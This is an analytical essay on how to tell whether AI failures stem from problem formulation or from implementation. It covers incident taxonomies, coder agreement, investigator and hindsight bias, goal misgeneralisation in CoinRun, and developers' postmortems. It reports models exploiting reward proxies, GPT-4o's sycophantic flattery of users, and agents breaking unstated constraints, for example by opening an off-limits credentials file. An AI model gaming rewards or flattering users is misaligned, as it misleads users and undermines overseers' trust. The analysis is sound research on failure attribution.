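Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, shows how little a visible symptom reveals about its cause. The term in the title means that a system is failing while every measurement its operators have in place looks normal. Bajaj sorts incidents into six classes and gives three examples that a user might describe in the same words, as a language model giving wrong output:

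- A New York lawyer filed a brief citing six court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Bajaj puts this under safety and compliance, because nobody checked the citations against a legal database.
- A model gives outdated advice on regulations because its search index is old. This is an integration failure.
- A model's answers change after its provider updates it without notice. This is model drift.

Each needs a different remedy, so the distinctions are useful, but they don't settle whether formulation or implementation was at fault. In the lawyer's case, one investigator might blame the decision to use a text generator for legal research, and another might accept that decision and blame the missing check.

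The paper's examples from training come closer to the distinction. Developers often train a language model to score well with a *reward model*, a proxy that predicts what people would prefer. The language model may learn to exploit faults in the proxy's predictions, so that its scores rise while people like its answers less. Another example is an implementation fault. According to Bajaj, a widely used training library miscalculated a ratio that affected how models learned. In both cases the usual training charts looked healthy. A contributor found the miscalculation by comparing the code with a published formula. There is no such formula for what people want, so developers can detect faults in the proxy only by collecting fresh judgements from people.

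Bajaj's main statistic is that 53% of incidents were silent, meaning no alert fired. The abstract refers to 50 real-world incidents, but 14 are synthetic composites, and the 53% is 19 of the 36 real ones. Five of those 19 are evaluation failures, a class that is silent by definition. Without that class, the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. One of the paper's opening examples, the British Post Office's Horizon system, was conventional accounting software rather than AI.

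The paper reports counts for the six classes but not for their sub-classes, so its results cannot be recoded under the narrow and broad rules.

### What a high kappa shows

To test the classes, Bajaj asked a second person to label 20 incidents using only the definitions and the incident descriptions. They agreed on all 20. The agreement expected by chance was 0.21, so kappa is:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (1 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 1

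Twenty agreements out of 20 are also compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 83%, which would give a kappa of about 0.79. The second annotator, Mukund Pandey, is a Meta engineer who wrote one of the related studies the paper cites. Bajaj discloses this link and writes that Pandey finished labelling before they discussed the definitions. The link doesn't invalidate the test, but two people who work on the same kind of failure may share assumptions that a lawyer or nurse would not.

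Two of the 20 incidents involved invented legal advice or citations. Their mechanism fit the class for model faults, and their harm fit the class for compliance breaches. Both annotators chose the compliance class, so their labels agree but record the consequence of each failure rather than its origin.

Kappa measures whether coders share a rule. Suppose that among 100 failures, 20 have only a formulation fault, 20 have only an implementation fault and 60 have both. One pair of coders always chooses the earliest fault, so they attribute the 60 failures with both faults to formulation. Another pair always chooses the fault nearest the harm, so they attribute the same 60 to implementation.

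| Coding rule | Kappa within the pair | Share attributed to formulation |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest fault | 1 | 80% |
| Fault nearest the harm | 1 | 20% |

Each pair applied its rule correctly, and more training would not make the two results agree. Likewise, the discussions that raised MAST's kappa made its labels more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate.

A low kappa is more informative, because it means the results depend on who did the coding. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, had three more language models judge the same final answers against the correct ones. The models disagreed about the causes of failure despite identical inputs and definitions.

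Besides using a second coder, researchers can check a label by testing whether it is more common in failed runs than in successful ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* reports this comparison for its agents. With one model, the label "incorrect verification" applied to 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With another, it applied to 94% and 50%. These gaps are large, but they don't show that poor checking caused the failures, because a label for approving wrong output is bound to be common in runs that end with wrong output. A repair test would be stronger evidence.

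### Investigators find what they look for

The safety researchers Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel call a related problem "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find". Every method of investigation is based on assumptions about how accidents happen, and investigators tend to find causes that fit those assumptions.

*One event, three investigations* (Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson, 2017) examines an unusual case in which three Swedish bodies investigated the same death. In October 2010, a hospital short of intensive-care beds moved a heart patient to another unit overnight. The staff there did not set the monitor to allow for her temporary pacemaker, so the monitor failed to give the proper alarm, and a nurse later found her lifeless.

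| Investigator | Time taken | Length of report |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital | 4 months | 14 pages |
| The health-care regulator | 24 months | 18 pages |
| The national accident investigation authority | 33 months | 81 pages |

The hospital and the accident authority each named four causes, all within the hospital and the roughly six hours between the transfer and the death. They included a poor handover and the staff's use of the monitor. The regulator, whose job was to review the hospital's inquiry, adopted the same account. Wrigstad and colleagues argue that all three treated the death as the result of staff departing from safe procedure. The accident authority knew that there had been 17 earlier reports about heart monitoring in that unit and that the monitor's manual was 366 pages long, but it still concentrated on how managers controlled the staff's work.

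An investigator looking for specification errors might have asked why the monitor relied on a busy nurse to indicate that the patient had a pacemaker. None of the three reports discussed how the staff and the equipment worked together. The reports' agreement is weak evidence that they identified the true causes, especially as the later investigators could draw on the hospital's report. But Wrigstad and colleagues' preferences could also have shaped their findings, as they favour explanations based on whole systems and found that the reports lacked them. Their analysis doesn't rule out that a better handover would have saved the patient.

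Experiments give firmer evidence that the method of recording causes affects the result. In *An illusion of objectivity in workplace investigation* (2019), professionals and students investigated a simulated industrial accident. Some recorded causes on a common type of checklist, and others described them in their own words. Those who used the checklist identified the causes less accurately and blamed the worker more, and the professionals who used it also looked at less of the evidence. A taxonomy of AI failures is also a checklist, but nobody has shown that it has the same effect on people who code written reports.

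Experts can show such bias too. *Measuring base-rate bias error in workplace safety investigators* gave people an account of an accident that implicated a worker and a tyre equally. Professional investigators blamed the worker more, by 0.97 standard deviations, compared with 0.32 for lay people, and still considered themselves objective. *Investigating Industrial Investigators* found that knowing a worker's or a machine's safety record skewed professionals' conclusions, but that teaching them about tunnel vision reduced the effect.

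The order of questions can also affect which cause is recorded. Johnson and Bowell offer a flowchart for minor incidents in which, on one branch, the question about maintenance comes before those about operator error and broken equipment. They allow a busy investigator to stop at the first potential cause. If an incident involved both poor maintenance and a faulty component, an investigator who stopped there would record only the maintenance.

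In *What you find is not always what you fix*, Lundberg et al. (2010) interviewed 22 investigators about what influences their recommendations besides the causes they find. These other influences are another reason not to infer a cause from the part someone repaired.

### Judging a specification after the failure

Johnson and Holloway suspected that investigators who blame requirements often show *hindsight bias*, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning what it was.

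Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested this with a decision much like one about requirements. A city had to decide whether to employ a bridge operator in winter, at $100,000 a year, to prevent a flood that would do $1,000,000 of damage. The precaution was worthwhile if

$100,000 < probability of a flood × $1,000,000

that is, if the yearly probability exceeded 10%. The researchers played 76 students almost the same recorded evidence. Some heard it as a planning meeting before the winter, and six of 25 (24%) wanted the operator. The others heard it as a trial after a flood, and 29 of 51 (57%) held that the city should have hired one, although the judge had told them to use only the information available when the city decided. In half of the trials the judge also warned about hindsight and asked the students to imagine other outcomes. It made almost no difference (56% against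 58%).

*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), by the psychologist who introduced such experiments in 1975, also concludes that warnings have no discernible effect. The bias may be less universal than that history suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page that tracks attempts to repeat the 1975 work, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. Both failures also looked at symptoms of depression, so they may share data. Rubin quotes researchers who did not find an expected effect in a 2026 study and concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general the bias is. An investigator who blames a specification is therefore not necessarily biased.

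The severity of the harm can also affect judgements. In *Investigators are human too* (Lea, Budworth and colleagues, 2025), 212 people read the same accounts of hospital incidents with different endings. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average rating of the staff's responsibility rose from 2.99 when the patient suffered little or no harm to 3.25 when the patient died. The effect was weaker among experts in patient safety. Ratings of how avoidable the incident was did not change, but they were already close to 4 when there was little or no harm, and every participant knew that something had gone wrong.

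When classifying AI failures, coders may blame people more readily for a fatal crash than for a near miss with the same cause. If they do, a comparison of severe and minor failures would partly measure the coders' reactions to the outcome.

### Evidence that an error was foreseeable

Ignoring the outcome altogether would also be a mistake. *Hindsight Evidence*, a law review article, argues that an outcome can be legitimate evidence about how likely it was or how good the decision was. Suppose half of all target variables are poor, and that systems fail 40% of the time with a poor target and 10% of the time with a good one. After a failure, the probability that the target was poor is

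(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.8

An investigator who raises her estimate from 50% to 80% has reasoned correctly. She has learned that the target was probably poor, but she still doesn't know whether the team could have known that.

Documents from before the failure are the best evidence of what a team could have known. They might include a nurse's objection to the target, or a risk assessment that mentions rural patients. Uber's training of its operators to watch for jaywalkers is evidence of this kind.

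It also matters whether similar failures had already been reported elsewhere. Anyone who has chosen medical cost as a measure of patients' needs since 2019 could have read a study of the racial bias it caused, which was not available to the developers of older algorithms. An investigator could also ask whether the team could have afforded a check at the time, such as having nurses assess a random sample of patients.

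Where such records survive, a blind review could test whether a poor choice of target variable was foreseeable. Researchers would mix the original plan with plans for similar systems that worked well, give them to reviewers who don't know the outcomes, and ask which target variables look unsafe. Suppose 12 of 20 reviewers object to the hospital's use of emergency admissions. If an average of three object to the targets in the successful plans, the error was probably foreseeable. If an average of 11 do, the reviewers are merely suspicious of targets in general. Without the successful plans, a researcher would count every objection as a missed warning.

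## Whether evidence from narrow systems applies to general-purpose AI

Most of the evidence on where failures begin comes from systems built for one task. The health-care algorithm only predicted costs, and most practitioners Kalinowski and colleagues surveyed worked on classification or regression. People use general-purpose AI for many tasks that its developer did not list in advance. For example, the same language model may draft a contract for one person and advise another on a divorce.

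A finding about narrow systems applies to general-purpose AI only if both have the same stages of development, kinds of decision-makers, mix of faults, and way of recording failures. For example, a survey that ranks understanding the problem as the hardest stage is of little use for systems developed without that stage.

### Where a general model's specification comes from

One team chose emergency admissions as the only target variable for the hospital's ranking model. Suppose the hospital instead gives its nurses an assistant, built on a large language model, that reads patients' notes and suggests whom to visit. Nobody chooses a target variable for that task, and at least five things together specify what the assistant should do.

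| Part of the specification | Who sets it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining objective | Model developer | Predict the next word in a huge collection of text |
| Human preference data | Raters and users, with weights chosen by the developer | People preferred the politer of two answers |
| Written behavioural guidelines | Model developer | Do not flatter the user |
| Product's instructions | Hospital | Suggest patients whose illness would respond to monitoring |
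| Request | Nurse | "Who needs me this week?" |

The stages of development therefore happen twice. The developer trains, tests and releases a model, and then the hospital decides what its assistant is for, writes instructions and tests the result. The hospital's part resembles a narrow project, but teams tend to do it less carefully. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers writing prompts usually start with a short one and add instructions as they notice problems, whereas training a conventional model involves more structured experiments.

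The people involved also change with general-purpose AI. Gao and colleagues found that developers who build on other people's models were well aware of possible failures but often did too little about them in the earliest stages, including when they chose a model. Poor documentation from model makers makes this harder. Interviews with the hospital's team could reveal a badly chosen aim, but not a fault in the preference data, which nobody on the team has seen.

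The older findings probably apply to products like the nurses' assistant, because someone still has to decide what the product is for, know enough about home visits to write sensible instructions, and choose a measure of success. If the managers ask for the sickest patients, the assistant may suggest people already in hospice care, as the ranking model did. Yang and colleagues mention a real trip adviser that caused chaotic outings because it left out the prerequisites for the activities it suggested.

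The case for applying this evidence is weaker for the general-purpose model itself, because users bring it tasks that nobody foresaw. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. When such advice goes badly, it is hard to attribute the failure to problem formulation, because the developer never defined the task.

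A change to the model can also affect many products at once. If an update makes the hospital's assistant, a bank's chatbot and a tutoring app worse, a database might list three failures or one. Failures in narrow systems are usually counted as separate events, and confidence intervals calculated from those counts rely on the same assumption.

### An unintended goal from a sound objective

A model can also learn the wrong goal even when its developers have set the right one. In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent starts at the left of each level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an experiment in which the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran competently to the end of the level but generally ignored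 the coin. Researchers call this failure, in which a model's abilities carry over to new situations but its intended goal does not, *goal misgeneralisation*.

A simple score can make an agent look partly successful when it hasn't learned the intended goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The researchers thought the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could alone explain the difference. Presumably both agents often ran into the coin on their way through the level.

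The reward in this game was correctly specified. The agent earned it by getting the coin, wherever the coin was, so an agent that maximised it in every level would have done what the designers wanted. The code had no bug either, and nobody departed from the plan. But getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not favour learning one over the other.

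*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and reported that when the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training, the agent learned to find it anywhere. This repair test suggests that the training levels caused the failure. One could therefore call it a data fault and assign it to implementation if the designers had planned more varied levels, or to formulation if they had not.

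That would be reasonable, but it uses both terms more broadly than usual. In most underspecified training pipelines the developers have left out a requirement, whereas here the requirement was in the reward. A researcher with only two categories would have to assign such cases by convention, so it is better to count them separately. The experiment shows that a sound objective is not enough to prevent failure, but a small agent trained on one game cannot show how often language models fail this way.

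### Two developers' accounts from 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic each published an explanation of a serious failure in 2025. OpenAI's failure was an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

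During this part of training, the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the training process makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Those ratings are a flawed proxy for good answers because people sometimes prefer to be agreed with. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the flattery worse in some cases.

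OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, but none of its launch evaluations measured flattery. A small group of users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released the update because of the users' positive reactions. The user trials relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, so they partly shared the flaw in the new reward.

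This seems to be a formulation fault, because OpenAI had changed what counted as success and training produced the behavior that the rewards favored. But OpenAI's written guidelines, the Model Spec, already discouraged flattery. An investigator who treats those guidelines as the specification could say that the specification was sound and that training failed to implement it. The two readings differ only because a general model has several specifications, which can conflict.

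Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the systems that run its Claude models, all of them in August and early September:

- A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but a routine change in how the company balanced traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour.
- A wrong setting occasionally made models insert unlikely text, such as Thai characters in an English answer.
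- New code for choosing the next word exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. The most probable word sometimes disappeared from consideration. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the fault, and engineers removed it because they thought they had solved the underlying problem.

These were implementation faults, because nobody had changed what Claude was meant to do. One upstream fault can also affect platforms unevenly. The routing error peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests on Google's. The wrong setting affected neither platform.

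Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. User complaints prompted the investigation, and OpenAI also relied partly on user feedback to recognise its problem. In both cases, users could compare the model with a better version from the week before. They have no such comparison for faults present since launch, so the records of general models, like operators' records, probably under-represent those faults.

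### Accounts from 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about its coding tool to three changes, which together involved several kinds of fault. The classification in the last column is not Anthropic's.

| Change | In effect | What went wrong | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, to make answers faster | 4 March to 7 April | Users preferred better answers to faster ones | Formulation |
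| Clearing old reasoning from sessions left idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug cleared it on every later turn instead of once | Implementation |
| An instruction to keep messages short | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality fell, by 3% on one evaluation | Specification error |

To users, the three changes looked like one broad and inconsistent decline. InfoQ (2026) reported that the engineer Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching code before changing it to editing it straight away. Such an audit can establish that behaviour changed, but only Anthropic could inspect the changes that caused it. The company used a repair test to find the harmful instruction, removing lines from the prompt and measuring the effect. The changes affected Claude Code and two related products, but not customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's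 programming interface.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI traced the fault to a reward designed to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality, which users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to be higher for answers that mentioned one of these creatures. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

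OpenAI applied the reward only when training that personality, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when the personality was not in use. OpenAI then trained on some of the model's own answers, which reinforced the pattern. This is close to goal misgeneralisation, but not a pure case, because the reward itself was flawed. Only the spread to other settings resembles the CoinRun result. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so it showed the same pattern even though it never offered the personality.

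Companies' accounts of failures show that general-purpose models have both formulation and implementation faults. The accounts cannot show which is more common, because companies choose which failures to explain and write the explanations themselves.

### Experiments on incomplete instructions

Experiments on prompts provide better evidence about one part of the specification. Researchers remove something from a complete instruction and measure how much worse the result is, which amounts to a repair test in reverse.

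Yang and colleagues listed 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products) and wrote prompts that each stated half of a task's requirements. Models met a requirement 22.6% less often on average when the prompt left it out. But in 41.1% of cases, they met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. They met unstated requirements about format much more reliably (70.7%) than ones that apply only in some situations (22.9%), such as warning about bad weather.

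Models that met an unstated requirement did not always keep meeting it after an update. When the researchers moved to a newer version, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. A hospital could have this problem without changing its instructions or code. The developer's update would trigger the failure, but the hospital would have been relying on behaviour it never asked for.

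Stating every requirement does not fully solve the problem. Models met 98.7% of requirements when given them one at a time, but GPT-4o met only 85.0% when given 19 together. Those models are now old, and newer ones may handle long lists better.

Recent experiments with newer models still find that vague or incomplete instructions have large effects. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four kinds of agent software on 48 tasks, totaling 20,160 runs. When the goal was vague or missing, the task completion rate was 57.2 percentage points lower than with full instructions. Some agents had stopped to ask for information and received no answer. When the constraints were vague or missing, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0 points. An agent might, for example, set a folder's permissions correctly but open a credentials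 file that was off limits under the full instructions.

A missing goal is close to a fault of problem formulation, while a missing constraint is a different kind of specification error. The difference affects what gets recorded, because a user can see that work is unfinished, but finished work that broke an unstated rule looks like a success. The 73-point fall needs careful reading because the researchers judged agents by rules the agents had not been given.

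Incomplete instructions can also be impossible to detect from the output. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested the common assumption that a model will give varying answers to an unclear request. One of their tasks asks for the largest value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and words. The model always returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's author wanted the largest whole number. Over ten attempts per task, models kept to a single wrong reading in 23% to 55% of tasks that had been made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, compared with roughly 10% of the original tasks. On a set of harder competition problems, however, removing information made almost no difference to this rate.

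*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in agents that search the web and write long reports. Removing key details from a question lowered scores by 26% to 65%, but the cited sources supported the reports' claims about as well as before. When a question about a drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery no longer mentioned the surgery, the report was mostly about patients who cough up blood. The two agents trained specially for research asked for clarification on at most 2% of the questions with details removed, and GPT-5.4 did so on 13% to 18%.

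The researchers removed the information themselves, so these results don't show how often real instructions are incomplete. Wen and colleagues offer limited evidence from three junior researchers who asked their own questions. In 203 cases, a junior researcher tried again after a disappointing answer, and 176 of the new questions (87%) included information missing from the first. But the junior researchers could fix a failure only by rewriting the question, so this figure has the same bias as any study that attributes a failure to the part someone fixed.

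Better instructions help. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) reports average gains of 15% to 82% when users followed guidelines on what to include in their prompts. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) judged that between 16% and just over half of the questions in several standard tests were underspecified, like the one in their title. Models scored higher after the researchers rewrote those questions, so some of the models' apparent failures came from how the questions were written.

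It is harder to tell how many of the remaining failures come from misunderstanding and how many from poor execution. The best agent in *ICAE-Bench* (2026) scored only 38.2% on building software from vague requests, but that score does not separate the two. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured them separately on 100 jobs adapted from the freelance site Upwork. Each model questioned a simulated client, then answered questions about the requirements and, in a separate run, built the software. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on the questions about requirements, and its software passed every test in 67 of the 100 jobs.

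Those scores seem to suggest that execution is the weaker skill, but a job has about five questions and passing requires getting everything right. If the model understood each requirement independently with a probability of 0.875, it would understand all five in only about half of the jobs:

0.875⁵ ≈ 0.51

Misunderstanding could therefore account for all 33 failures, or for few if the model's wrong answers were concentrated in a handful of jobs. The two scores had a correlation of 0.89 across nine models, but this may mean only that stronger models are better at both. The simulated clients also knew exactly what they wanted, whereas a real client who has chosen the wrong product could answer every question and still get useless software.

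### Which findings transfer

The findings about proxies and tests apply to general models as well as narrow ones. Thumbs-up ratings were a misleading proxy for OpenAI, much as medical costs were for the designers of the health-care algorithm, and in both cases a test with the same flaw gave reassuring results. Inferring a cause from a symptom is also difficult in general models, as the three overlapping changes to Claude Code illustrate. It may even be harder than in narrow systems, because the evidence is divided between the developer and its customers.

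The interviews and surveys about unclear aims and missing domain knowledge apply only to products built on general models, because they describe teams that, like the hospital, have a particular purpose and particular users. The developer of a general model mostly lacks both. Even for products, the older rankings of the stages where failures originate need adjusting. A product team that doesn't train its own model may collect no training data, so some of the data problems that Sambasivan and colleagues described would occur at the model's developer, where the product team cannot see them.

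Percentages from narrow systems, such as HSE's share for specification, do not transfer to general-purpose models because they depend on a mix of faults and a reporting system that those models don't share. The split between formulation and implementation also needs to be changed, because goal misgeneralisation and harmful uses that nobody planned don't fit naturally into either category. Studies of agent traces and of Microsoft's language-model services do cover general models, but neither kind can detect a wrongly chosen task, so they cannot provide equivalent percentages for these models.
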